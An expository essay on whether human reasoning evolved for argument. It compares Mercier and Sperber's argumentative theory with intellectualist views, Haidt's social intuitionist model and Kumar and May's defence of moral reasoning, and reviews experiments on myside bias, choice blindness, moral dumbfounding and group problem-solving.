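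Reasoning may also have evolved for solving problems together. Keith Frankish raised this possibility in his commentary, noting that early human societies depended heavily on collective action and that group discussion is often very good at finding the right answer. Roy Baumeister and two colleagues added that people seek the truth collectively, with each generation building on what earlier ones knew about cooking, farming and much else. On this account, reasoning serves its purpose when a group finds the right answer. Myside bias is again the difficulty, because partners in an inquiry ought to volunteer the weaknesses of their own proposals, and Mercier and Sperber say that people mostly don't. A defender could reply that leaving criticism to others saves effort, but Mercier and Sperber already use that explanation.

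In *The enduring enigma of reason*, Catarina Dutilh Novaes disputes Mercier and Sperber's claim that reason must have evolved to benefit individuals rather than groups. She also doubts that myside bias is an adaptation, and suggests looking at how social and cultural environments shape the way people make and judge arguments. If they do shape it, we would expect both skills to vary a good deal between societies.

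Mercier and Sperber expect less variation, at least in how people judge arguments. In reply to a different critic, they point out that adults in many traditional societies mostly give children orders and rarely explain their requests. Children there still learn to tell at least some strong arguments from weak ones. This is useful evidence, though they admit that very young children in experiments may be responding to a piece of information without realizing that the speaker is offering it as a reason.

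In *Why reason?*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny describes the dispute with the intellectualists as partly about whether private or public reasoning came first. On the standard view, as he describes it, individuals became better thinkers and then began to reason together. Mercier and Sperber think the public use came first. The order may matter less than it seems, since natural selection could later have shaped reasoning for whichever uses benefited people.

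By the time of their book, Mercier and Sperber had made justification part of their theory, but they meant justification to other people. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb, also commenting in 2011, thought that justifying a choice to oneself might work quite differently. They studied the decoy effect, which can be seen in a shopper who is torn between a cheap camera and a good one. If the shop adds a third camera that is slightly worse than the good one and costs more, the shopper becomes more likely to buy the good one. The effect grew when experimenters told people that they would have to justify their choice to others, as Mercier and Sperber predict, because "it's better than that one" is an easy justification to give. When experimenters instead prompted people to think about regret, the effect disappeared. Connolly and Reb concluded that a shallow rationale may satisfy an uncritical audience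 but not a thoughtful person justifying a choice to themselves.

The result is some evidence against the view that people are always undemanding when they justify something alone. But Connolly and Reb accept that reasoning is mainly for persuasion, and they regard regret as a separate mechanism that helps people choose well.

Frankish predicts almost the opposite about private justification. He suggests that people like to have settled opinions, so they collect arguments to keep themselves from wavering later. When Ruth lies awake composing replies, she may be trying to convince her future self rather than her friend. Mercier and Sperber would say that she is preparing for the next time somebody challenges her. An experimenter might test these explanations against each other by convincing people that nobody would ever ask about their opinion. If the bias remained just as strong, that would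 favor Frankish's explanation.

Mercier and Sperber propose another way to distinguish their view from the intellectualist one. If people make a poor choice because it is easy to justify, distracting them should improve the choice by giving them less chance to reason. An intellectualist would usually expect distraction to do harm. Baumeister and his colleagues found that logical reasoning deteriorated quickly when people were distracted. Both predictions may be right for different tasks, since logic problems require reasoning but reasoning may cause some bad purchases.

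### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Jonathan Haidt's 2001 paper *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* sets out the theory behind his better-known interviews about the brother and sister. It presents the theory as a diagram of two people whose intuitions, judgments and reasons affect one another through six links. Ruth's evening illustrates most of these links.

1. Intuitive judgment. An event triggers an intuition, and a verdict comes to mind without effort. Ruth hears her brother's plan and it strikes her as wrong.
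2. Post hoc reasoning. Having reached her verdict, she looks for reasons to support it, as she does on the drive home.
3. Reasoned persuasion. One person gives another her reasons, and they work, if they do, by triggering a new intuition in the listener. Ruth's friend makes her picture her father alone from Monday to Friday.
4. Social persuasion. Ruth may move toward a view just because people she likes hold it, even if they give no reasons.
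5. Reasoned judgment. Occasionally someone reasons her way to a verdict against her own intuition. Haidt thought this was rare and happened mainly when the intuition was weak and the person had the capacity to think the matter through.
6. Private reflection. While thinking about a case, often by imagining someone else's position, a person may call up a second intuition that conflicts with her first.

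Haidt's model includes reasoned persuasion as well as post hoc reasoning, though people who cite him to show that moral reasoning is useless tend to forget this. In his model, the reasons Ruth made up after the fact may still change her friend's judgment, even though they did nothing to produce her own. Levine makes a similar point in *how intuitions relate to reasons*, where a parent who tells a child not to trust the government may be shaping intuitions the child will have years later. Levine thinks people can often judge the cogency of other people's reasons pretty well, so anyone who wants to spread an intuition should find coherent reasons for it.

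In 2011 Mercier and Sperber described Haidt's account as very similar to their argumentative theory, but limited to the special case of moral reasoning. Mercier, quoted by Pérez Zafrilla, called his own theory a "refinement" of Haidt's model. Haidt, Mercier and Sperber all think that intuition produces most moral judgments, that people who reason alone mostly defend those judgments, and that when people change their minds, someone else has usually prompted it.

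The two accounts differ over what happens in the listener. In Haidt's model, the friend's remark works because it makes Ruth feel something about her father, such as pity. Mercier and Sperber would say she intuits that the remark itself is a good objection. Both probably happen at once in this conversation, but a different remark could help distinguish the two effects. If the friend had said, "A man on my street died alone last winter," that would be at least as sad but much less relevant to whether Ruth's father would be better off in a home. If reasons work only through the feelings they arouse, the two remarks should move Ruth about equally. If she also judges how well a reason supports the conclusion, the remark about her father should move her more.

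Pérez Zafrilla thinks that Mercier's refinement leaves morality out. As he reads it, people give way in a moral argument to protect their reputations, for fear that others will notice their hypocrisy. Following Kant, he calls this prudence. He adds that people with such motives could never recognize that one of their society's conventions was immoral.

The criticism confuses what a trait evolved for with what a person wants. People eat because they are hungry and seldom think about survival. Similarly, people may have evolved to care about justice because those who cared were more welcome as partners, but they would still care about justice itself. Pérez Zafrilla is right, however, to ask how anyone comes to reject their own group's conventions.

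### The defence of moral reasoning

Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, whose members picketed military funerals and denounced gay people. She spent years debating strangers on Twitter, some of whom became friends and pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs. She left the church in 2012. She says she lowered her guard only because they were kind, and that she might never have changed her views without their arguments.

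In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May argue that pessimists about moral reasoning rely on weak evidence and a caricature of reasoning.

The evidence Kumar and May consider weakest comes from experiments on disgust. Researchers had reported that a foul smell or a bitter drink made people judge others more harshly, which suggested that unrelated emotions control moral judgment. A later meta-analysis that included unpublished studies found a tiny effect at best, and even that probably reflected journals' preference for positive results. Kumar and May also doubt that Haidt's interviewees lacked reasons, since the interviewees may have been reasoning unconsciously about the risk of harm.

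Kumar and May are less successful with the evidence about ethics professors. Eric Schwitzgebel and his collaborators found that people who study moral arguments for a living are no more likely than other academics to vote, return library books, answer students' emails or give to charity. Kumar and May reply that ethicists mostly write about public policy, so their library habits show little about the power of moral argument. That is fair for library books, but moral philosophers have argued about charity since at least 1972, when Peter Singer claimed that people in rich countries ought to give far more. Meat is an exception, as ethicists do behave differently from other academics there.

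Kumar and May count as reasoning any rule-governed inference from some beliefs to others, which may be unconscious and may take years. They consider it a caricature to picture reasoning as a person consciously deliberating by herself about reasons on a page. Sometimes people reason by applying or revising a general principle. In one experiment, people who agreed that one should do whatever saves the most lives became less sure after reading about a surgeon who kills one patient to give his organs to five others. People also try to treat like cases alike. Someone who would never support cruelty to dogs may come to wonder about pigs, especially if a friend keeps bringing up how intelligent they are. People also take what others do as evidence of what is right or feasible, which Kumar and May call social proof.

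Their best evidence that arguments affect behaviour comes from a university dining hall. Researchers randomly assigned students in an ethics class to study an argument for either vegetarianism or charitable giving, then used meal vouchers to track what they bought. Over the following weeks, those who had studied the argument for vegetarianism bought slightly more meatless meals, and a later study found the same. The effect is small, but it is hard to attribute to people telling an experimenter what he wanted to hear.

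The evidence on treating like cases alike is more ambiguous. People who have just said it would be wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others become more likely to say it would also be wrong to divert the trolley onto one person. Many psychologists treat this as an irrational effect of question order, but Kumar and May think people are being consistent. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a person can make her second answer match her first and still answer differently when the order is reversed.

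The disagreement with Haidt is partly about words. He would probably call intuition what Kumar and May call unconscious reasoning, and social proof closely resembles his social persuasion. If reasoning means only weighing explicit reasons, a diner who orders the vegetarian dish because everyone else does is not reasoning. Kumar and May acknowledge that it is often unclear whether such a person treats other people's choices as evidence or just wants to fit in.

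Kumar and May also have to answer the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who observed that the arguments against slavery, duelling and footbinding were familiar long before those practices ended. They reply that moral arguments, like avocado trees, can take many years to bear fruit. Phelps-Roper's years on Twitter are an example. But the longer an argument takes to work, the harder it is to know that it caused the change. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants thinks that slavery ended partly because wage labour offered an alternative. Kumar and May respond that a workable alternative strengthens a moral argument by removing an objection to it, as good meatless food does for the argument for vegetarianism. This is reasonable, but it means that the same history can support either side.

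Kumar and May are closer to Mercier and Sperber than to Kohlberg. They agree that rationalization is common and think moral reasoning is more likely to lead to progress when people talk with others whose ideas and experiences differ from their own. They add that these people should trust and respect one another, a condition the argumentative theory stresses less.

The table sets out what each view leads one to expect.

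| View | Someone reasoning alone | People who disagree and talk | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative theory | Mostly finds support for what she already thinks | Improve their views if they share a goal, because they accept better arguments | People are deeply biased when they judge challenges to their own views |
| Intellectualist view, including later use for planning | Corrects mistakes, especially if she is able and reflective | Gain mainly from extra information and a second check | Able, reflective people do no better alone than those who trust their first thought |
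| Norman's intention alignment | Has less use for reasoning, though it can still help her understand the world | Move closer together when they have to act jointly | Talking leaves people who must act together as far apart as before |
| Haidt's social intuitionist model | Rarely changes a moral judgment unless a new intuition comes to mind | Change when a reason triggers a new intuition, or when people they like disagree with them | A relevant reason persuades more than an irrelevant one that arouses the same feeling |
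| Kumar and May's defence of moral reasoning | May change her views and behaviour a little after reading an argument | Change more, often slowly, if they trust one another | Moral arguments have no lasting effect on what people do |

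## Do people judge other people's arguments better than their own?

Suppose Ruth comes to accept the care home. A year later, an acquaintance shows her the arguments against care homes that she wrote down after the drive, but tells her a stranger wrote them. She doesn't recognize them and thinks they are weak. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts this kind of reaction. There is plenty of evidence that people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but much less agreement that they are objective when they evaluate them.

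### Arguing for one's own side

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) cites two older bodies of work on the quality of people's arguments. David Perkins found in 1985 that many people could justify their opinions only with arguments that made "superficial sense", and that education after primary school made little difference, according to the title of his paper. Deanna Kuhn asked people questions such as why released prisoners go back to crime, and many failed to offer genuine evidence for the cause they proposed.

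Keith Stanovich, Richard West and their collaborators have measured one-sidedness more directly, by asking people for arguments on an issue and counting those for and against each person's own position. People give more arguments for their own side, a tendency called myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reports that people who are willing to consider opposing views are less prone to most other biases, but that myside bias hardly varies with this trait. One study measured myside bias both in the arguments people generated and in how they evaluated evidence, then compared each measure with open-minded thinking and enjoyment of mental effort. None of the four correlations was significant, although an intellectualist would have expected reflective people to be less biased.

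Mercier (2011) argues in *Reasoning Serves Argumentation in Children* that children show the bias as soon as they begin to argue, which is harder to explain if people simply learn it.

Trouche and colleagues put a figure on the laziness. They gave 174 Americans, recruited online, five short logic puzzles. A typical puzzle of this kind says that a shop sells apples among other things and that none of its apples are organic, and asks what follows about its fruit. (Some of the fruit is not organic. It is tempting to say that none of it is.) Participants first gave a quick answer to each puzzle. They then saw the puzzles again, wrote an argument for each answer, and were free to change it. The average score was 2.9 out of 5 before they wrote their arguments and 2.9 afterwards. On the puzzle that the experimenters examined most closely, 141 people kept their answer and 23 changed it. They abandoned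 13% of valid answers and 17% of invalid ones, a difference well within chance. (The paper's discussion gives 5% for the invalid answers, which contradicts its results section, but neither figure suggests that people were noticing their mistakes.)

### Handing people back their own arguments

To test the asymmetry properly, the experimenters had to get people to judge their own arguments without realizing the arguments were theirs. Two of the experimenters, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall of Lund University, had a method from earlier work, in which they secretly swapped people's choices and found that people often fail to notice, an effect known as choice blindness.

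In the first experiment, 237 people chose one of five answers to each puzzle and explained their choice. Straight afterwards they saw each puzzle again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument, supposedly from another participant. They could then change their answer. On four of the puzzles the reminder was accurate. On the other, the experimenters gave a false reminder and presented the person's own answer and argument as the other participant's. People who had chosen a wrong answer were told they had chosen the right one, and people who had chosen the right answer were told they had chosen the most common wrong one.

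When the experimenters explained the trick, about half of the participants said they had noticed it, and the main analysis leaves them out. The second experiment used the same procedure on the 174 people who had first given quick answers, and the results were very similar.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who did not notice the swap | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
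| Rejected it when their answer was valid | 41% (18 of 44) | 43% (16 of 37) |
| Rejected it when their answer was invalid | 66% (42 of 64) | 69% (34 of 49) |

People rejected more than half of the arguments they had thought good enough to write down a few minutes earlier. The odds of rejection were nearly three times as high when the argument supported an invalid answer as when it supported a valid one. This was much better than when they were writing the arguments and almost completely failed to tell valid answers from invalid ones. They were still some way from objective, accepting about a third of their own arguments for wrong answers and rejecting about two-fifths of those for right ones.

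The share of correct answers also rose, from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second. Part of this rise comes from the set-up, because participants started with five options, while the second stage in effect offered them two, one of which was right. Guessing at that stage would have made 50% of their answers correct.

When the experimenters relabelled an argument, readers thought both that somebody else had written it and that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues think the disagreement mattered more. They cite older experiments in which people accepted most arguments for conclusions they agreed with, even though they hadn't written the arguments, and barely distinguished the valid ones from the invalid. If they are right, people would be as lenient with an ally's argument as with their own.

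Another possible reason some people rejected their own logical arguments is that they simply preferred whichever answer they believed was theirs. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries and used the same trick on one of the estimates. Participants had no arguments to judge, but they still leaned toward the figure they mistook for their own.

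This preference does not explain why they rejected arguments for wrong answers more often. But the design allows another explanation. Everyone who read their own argument for a wrong answer saw the right answer beside it, so they may have recognized the right answer without finding any fault in the argument.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover article about the experiments, suggests that the people who missed the swap may not have been paying much attention. People who had solved the puzzle noticed the swap more often than those who had not (64% against 41% in the first experiment), so the analysis leaves out many of the better reasoners. But inattention alone would not make people reject bad arguments more often than good ones. There seems to be no published direct replication, though one would be useful because the two analyses included only 194 people in total.

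In another experiment, which Mercier and Sperber mention in their replies to critics, people read equally strong arguments from either someone they highly trusted or someone they highly distrusted. As the theory predicts, the source did not seem to affect how they evaluated the arguments.

### Evidence of bias in evaluation

The best-known evidence on the other side is a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain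 the outcome. Students on both sides thought the study that supported their view was better done and more convincing. They also said that reading the two studies had left them more committed to their original view.

Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) told participants to set their feelings aside and fairly rate the strength of arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants still gave higher ratings to arguments for their own side. They also spent longer on the opposing arguments, largely finding fault with them, and those who knew most about politics were among the most biased. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* lists several more studies in which people judged everyday arguments to be better when they agreed with the claim.

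These results may not show the "deep bias" that Mercier and Sperber said would count against their theory, although they look like it. It can be reasonable to think less of a study because its conclusion seems false, just as you would doubt a kitchen scale that showed an apple weighing nine kilos.

For example, suppose a student is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks that half of all studies are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, and that the other half are so flawed that they are right only half the time. She then reads a study that finds no deterrent effect. On her assumptions, a sound study had an 18% chance of finding this (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), and a flawed one had a 50% chance. Under Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, she should lower the chance that this study is sound from 50% to about 26%. If it had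 found a deterrent effect, she should have raised the chance to about 62%. She can therefore reasonably rate a study that contradicts her view as worse than one that supports it, even if both used the same method.

Her belief should still fall from 90% to about 79%. If she then reads a second study that does find a deterrent effect, it should return to 90% and go no higher. On these assumptions, the students' harsh ratings were defensible, but their growing confidence was not. However, Lord and his colleagues asked the students to report how their views had changed, which is weaker evidence than measuring the views before and after.

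Even hardening one's view is sometimes defensible. John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky (2016) used a model of beliefs about climate change to show that people who distrust scientists enough can move away from the scientists' conclusion while following Bayes's theorem. Whether the distrust is reasonable is a separate question, as it was for Moana and Teiki.

*Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* distinguishes *myside bias*, which concerns a person's own stance, from *belief bias*, which concerns how plausible a conclusion seems. The two are hard to separate in an experiment because people nearly always find their own stance plausible. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) argued that many experiments on politically motivated reasoning have this problem, since people's politics and their prior beliefs are correlated. It is fair to conclude from experiments like Taber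 and Lodge's that prior views affect evaluation, but these experiments don't establish how much of the effect is irrational.

Mercier instead thinks that people first evaluate an argument against their view fairly, find it too weak to change their minds, and then produce counterarguments to justify rejecting it. If nobody answers these counterarguments, they accumulate. He imagines Sarah and Martin arguing about the apartment by text message. If Martin can no longer use his phone after making his point about the commute, Sarah keeps thinking of replies and becomes more confident in Soho. People reading a newspaper or taking part in a psychology experiment also have nobody to answer their counterarguments.

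In support, Mercier cites a puzzle about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Among people who gave wrong answers to puzzles like this and then read an argument for the right one, those who had been very confident were as likely to change their minds as those who had been less confident. He also notes that messages which backfire with some people often persuade others, typically those less opposed to begin with.

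The reply fits Taber and Lodge's finding that people lingered over opposing arguments, and it may explain why knowledge made the bias worse, since knowledgeable people can think of more objections. But it also makes fair evaluation very hard to observe, because people may already have begun to argue back by the time they rate an argument. Hurrying them could leave less time for counterarguments. Trouche and colleagues did this in one of the life-expectancy experiments, and participants favoured their supposed answers just as much. However, those participants saw opinions without arguments, so the result doesn't show what would happen with arguments. Mercier himself lists it as an open question whether prior beliefs bias evaluation from the start.

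### Whether people have reasons for condemning Julie and Mark

The rule about production also applies to moral arguments. In a 2012 experiment that Trouche and colleagues describe, people said how much they agreed with statements such as that it is morally reprehensible to do anything that might harm the innocent. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to reverse some of the statements, so that a person seemed to have agreed that such acts were permissible. More than half of the participants often missed the switch and gave coherent, detailed arguments for the opposite of what they had said.

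In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues altered 140 people's answers to political questions, and the participants corrected only half of the changes. Believing the altered answers were their own, and making up reasons for them, could change people's attitudes for some time afterwards. If Ruth's brother had convinced her that she had always favoured the care home, she would probably have found reasons for that too.

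It is harder to find out how people evaluate moral arguments. In Haidt's interviews about the brother and sister, Julie and Mark, people seemed to do it badly. He described what psychologists call *moral dumbfounding*, which is keeping a moral verdict while admitting that you can't give a reason for it.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that people do have reasons for their verdict. In the story, nobody comes to harm, but many readers don't believe this, or think that Julie and Mark could not have known it in advance. Others think incest is wrong whether or not it does harm. When the researchers excluded everyone who held one of these views, they found hardly anyone who was dumbfounded. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, also trace the verdict to reasons. It is reasonable to condemn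 someone for taking a risk even if it turned out well, as when a person drives home drunk and hits nobody.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, thought this was too lenient. A participant who ticks a box saying that incest might cause harm may have thought of harm only when she read the box. The researchers counted a reason as hers only if she had also mentioned it without prompting, and later studies also required her to apply it consistently to other cases. Few people met this standard for harm, and dumbfounding reappeared.

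So how common dumbfounding is depends on what counts as having a reason. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) suggest that it also varies from one moral principle to another. They compared people's verdicts with their justifications for three principles that seem to guide those verdicts. People generally cited the principles that harming by action is worse than harming by omission and that harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it. Their verdicts were also guided by the principle that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a side effect, but they generally did not cite it. A person who cannot state her reason may therefore still be following a principle that philosophers have defended at length.

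The interviews are poor evidence for or against the argumentative theory, because the interviewer's rebuttals depended on the premise that nobody could come to harm. A listener who doubts that premise is right not to be persuaded, and the rebuttals don't address the view that incest is wrong in itself.

### Reading moral arguments

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) ran a fairer test with the same story. They gave people either a strong or a weak argument that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that people feel disgust at incest because inbreeding endangered children in our evolutionary past, so the feeling is no reason to condemn a couple using contraception. The weak one was that if siblings made love there would be more love in the world. Some participants gave their verdict immediately, and others had to reflect for two minutes first. The strong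 argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among those who had time to reflect. Sykora, in *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*, reports a sample of 142 people from Harvard's study pool.

For some years this was among the best evidence that people respond to the quality of a moral argument, but it has not replicated well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which shares the original paper's title, reports two replications with Czech students, both preregistered (the researchers published their plan beforehand). In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to reflect made a detectable difference. A study of that size would very probably have detected a difference of a third of a standard deviation, so the true effect is likely to be smaller than that. In the second, with 717 students, the strong argument was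 more persuasive, but the effect was very small, and reflection did not increase it. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two other failures to replicate the 2012 paper, at least one of them of a separate experiment in that paper.

Mercier and Sperber have said that incest is an unusually hard case, so the effect might be small there but larger elsewhere. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, used two-option dilemmas, which most people find less repellent than incest. Participants chose an option, read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both, and then chose again. Those who read only opposing reasons were more likely to switch than those who read only supporting ones, but the effects were consistently small. Whatever they read, most people kept their first choice,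 and that choice predicted the final one far better than the reasons did. They also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably than the reasons against it.

These ratings are the most direct evidence that people judge moral reasons with a bias, though Mercier could again say that participants had been silently arguing back. The low rate of switching is weaker evidence against his theory than it looks, because the opposing reason in a typical dilemma is that five people will die, or that you would have to kill someone, and anyone who has made a choice has presumably thought of that already. Ruth, by contrast, changed her mind, if she did, because her friend pointed out something she had missed.

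Some people in such experiments would have changed their judgments anyway. Rehren (2020) asked people for the same moral judgments on different occasions and found that reasons did not easily explain the changes in their answers. Without a comparison group, researchers could easily mistake this drift for persuasion. The dining-hall study that Kumar and May describe had one, so drift is unlikely to explain its result.

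Children may also find moral arguments harder to judge than factual ones. Mercier reports that three-year-olds tend to believe someone who says a dog went a certain way "because I've seen him go in this direction" over someone who only repeats the claim. But in another experiment, children up to the age of eight had trouble telling strong arguments from poor ones when the conclusion was that some people should get a larger share.

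On logic puzzles, the asymmetry is moderately large. People hardly discriminate between good and bad arguments as they write them, but when they think they are judging someone else's, they reject the bad ones about 25 percentage points more often. For moral arguments, it is well established only that people produce biased ones. By the best estimate, strong moral arguments do almost no better than weak ones, though that estimate rests on a single, difficult case. No experiment appears to have shown people their own moral arguments as if they were a stranger's, which would directly test whether the asymmetry extends to them. Nearly all participants in these studies also read the arguments alone, so nobody could answer their objections.

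## Groups and individuals on problems with a known answer

If the argumentative theory is right, groups should do much better than individuals, because members can answer each other's objections. The best-known test is an experiment that David Moshman and Molly Geil published in 1998. They gave the Wason selection task, the four-card puzzle, to students working alone and to groups of five or six. About 9% of the individuals chose the right cards, compared with about 75% of the groups.

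Moshman and Geil concluded that the group members had reasoned together, and that imitation and pressure did not explain the result. Later experiments on the same task found smaller but still large gains. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, reported success rates of 9% for individuals and 50% for groups, and Mercier and his colleagues reported 20% and 63% in 2016.

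Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015) asked Americans, Indians, Japanese, European managers and psychologists of reasoning to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on a reasoning puzzle. Every sample underestimated how much discussion helps, and so did people who had just worked on the puzzle in a group.

### What one good solver could explain

A group of six is more likely than one person to include somebody who can solve the puzzle unaided, so groups could do better than individuals even if discussion only passed on the answer. In the simplest version of this idea, which psychologists call "truth wins", the group adopts the right answer if any member has it.

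Suppose a proportion *p* of people can solve the problem alone, and an experimenter randomly assigns people to groups of *n*. Each member fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the group has at least one solver, and therefore succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.09, the chance is about 38% for five people and 43% for six.

Moshman and Geil's 75% is far higher. Truth wins already assumes that solvers always persuade the others, so if 9% is the right figure, some groups must have found the answer although no member could have found it alone. Mercier and Sperber said in their interview with ProSocial World that this can happen when members combine parts of a solution that different people hold. For instance, one student might see why the 4 is useless, and another might ask what would happen if there were a vowel behind the 7.

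However, the formula is very sensitive to *p*, and a small sample of individuals gives only a rough idea of what *p* is.

| Share who can solve it alone | Expected success, groups of five | Expected success, groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 27% | 31% |
| 9% | 38% | 43% |
| 20% | 67% | 74% |

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, put the usual success rate for individuals at 10% to 20%. If the rate were 20%, "truth wins" would explain nearly all of Moshman and Geil's result. If they happened to get few solvers among the individuals, or many among the groups, it would look as if group members had discovered the answer together when solvers had persuaded the others.

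A safer method is to test everyone alone first and see which groups contain a solver. Trouche and colleagues did this with students in Neuchâtel, using a different puzzle in which Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that you can't tell, because you don't know whether Linda is married.

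Of the students in the analysis, 22% got this right alone. They then formed 22 groups of three to five, with an average of about four. For groups of that size, the formula predicts a success rate of about 63%, and 14 groups (64%) succeeded. The close match is partly a coincidence, because only 11 groups had a solver, fewer than the formula predicts. All 11 reached the right answer, and so did three groups in which every member had started out saying that you can't tell.

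### Arguments, confidence and majorities

People who have the right answer tend to be more confident in it, so a group could do well by following its most confident member, without judging anyone's arguments. Zarnoth and Sniezek saw this happen in 1997, when they had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. The pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right, and in 7 of the 12 where it was wrong.

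Trouche and colleagues printed the arguments on paper to remove signs of confidence, such as tone of voice and phrases like "it's obvious". In one experiment, 42 students in Paris answered the bat-and-ball puzzle and two similar ones. After each puzzle, they read an argument that an earlier participant had given. Students switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they had a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one. Nobody with the right answer switched after reading an argument for a wrong one, which happened in 35 cases.

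The puzzle about Linda gave much the same result online. Of 166 people who had answered "you can't tell", 65 changed their minds after reading one argument, and 62 of those could explain why the new answer was correct. To check whether the argument had persuaded people just by sounding clever, the experimenters changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which makes "you can't tell" correct, and showed people the old arguments again. Only one of 26 people gave up the correct answer.

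In the Neuchâtel groups, where confidence could have its usual effect, 11 groups included a solver. In four of them, the most confident member was not a solver, yet the solvers' answer won in all four. Four groups is a small sample, and it does not overturn Zarnoth and Sniezek's result. Some of Zarnoth and Sniezek's participants may have reached the right answer by guessing or poor reasoning, and so had no good argument to persuade a confident partner. Trouche and colleagues counted people as solvers only if they could justify the answer.

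Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found little sign that a majority sways people. They told participants how 50 other people had supposedly answered the puzzle about Linda. Even when 45 of the 50 had chosen the right answer, nobody with the usual wrong answer switched to the right one. When participants also read an argument for each side, 62% switched if the majority was right and 47% if it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

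Authority had more effect. When the experimenters announced the correct answer without an argument, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, compared with 78% when the announcement included an argument. But of the 22 who accepted the answer on authority alone, only seven could give a correct and complete argument for it. It may have been reasonable for the other 15 to trust the experimenters, who can be expected to know the answers to their own puzzles, but they would have had little argument to offer anyone who disagreed.

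### How a right answer spreads

In a large group, a solver can't talk to everyone, so her answer can spread widely only if the people she convinces can convince others. Claidière and colleagues tested this with 226 first-year students in Lyon, in 12 groups averaging 19 people. Each student could interact with at most eight immediate neighbours and wrote down an answer every minute. Students in six of the groups could talk, while those in the other six could show each other their answers but not talk.

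In the talking groups, the right answer to both puzzles spread from neighbour to neighbour, starting from 2 of 14 students in one case and 3 of 24 in the other. In the silent groups, students improved no faster after seeing their neighbours' answers than they had alone. One talking group started without anyone who had solved the puzzle, and nobody in it had the right answer at the end. Three groups in Neuchâtel had also started without a solver but found the answer, so groups can discover it together, though not reliably.

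In another experiment, Claidière and colleagues gave people a correct argument about Linda, collected new arguments from those it convinced, and passed these on to the next set of people, for eight generations in all. The last arguments were about as persuasive as the first, whereas stories usually lose detail as people retell them. People seem to have rebuilt the argument from their own understanding of it. Some participants read only a fragment saying that Linda's marital status made no difference. Among them, 26 understood or at least accepted the answer, and 18 of those wrote out the complete proof.

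The experimenters passed on only complete and correct arguments, so the chains do not show that good arguments would displace bad ones by themselves. They used a simulation to examine that question. Suppose that 10% of each generation solve the problem alone, and that half of the rest are persuaded if they hear a correct argument. The share who are right settles at about 18% if each person hears one argument picked at random from the previous generation, and at about half if each hears three. The truth-wins formula explains the difference, since it also gives the chance that at least one of *n* arguments is correct.

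People can also learn from one another without arguing. Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced discussion of the selection task with competitive auctions, in which people had conflicting interests. Participants learned as much as members of ordinary groups and applied what they learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attributed this to pooled information and feedback from payoffs. The result counts against the view that people must exchange arguments to make such gains. But an experimenter can pay people for right answers only if she already knows which answers are right, so she couldn't run an auction like this on whether Ruth's father ought to move.

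### Japan and Guatemala

Most of these participants were Western students, who may be unusually comfortable with open disagreement. Psychologists have often described East Asian cultures as less tolerant of it, and Confucian thinkers disapproved of argument. Mercier and three colleagues therefore gave Japanese participants a standard logical problem, first alone and then in groups. They did significantly better in groups, though a second attempt may be easier even without discussion. In a later experiment in Japan, participants also worked alone after the discussion, both immediately and after a delay, and again showed a robust improvement.

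Schooling could still explain the improvement in Japan, a rich country with excellent schools. Castelain, Girotto and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population*, ran two studies with indigenous Maya in Guatemala and observed the same improvement, so the benefit probably does not depend on a modern Western education. The studies do not show whether the benefit is equally large everywhere, and an intellectualist could also accept their results, since intellectualists too expect some gain from a second check.

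### Answers that nobody can demonstrate

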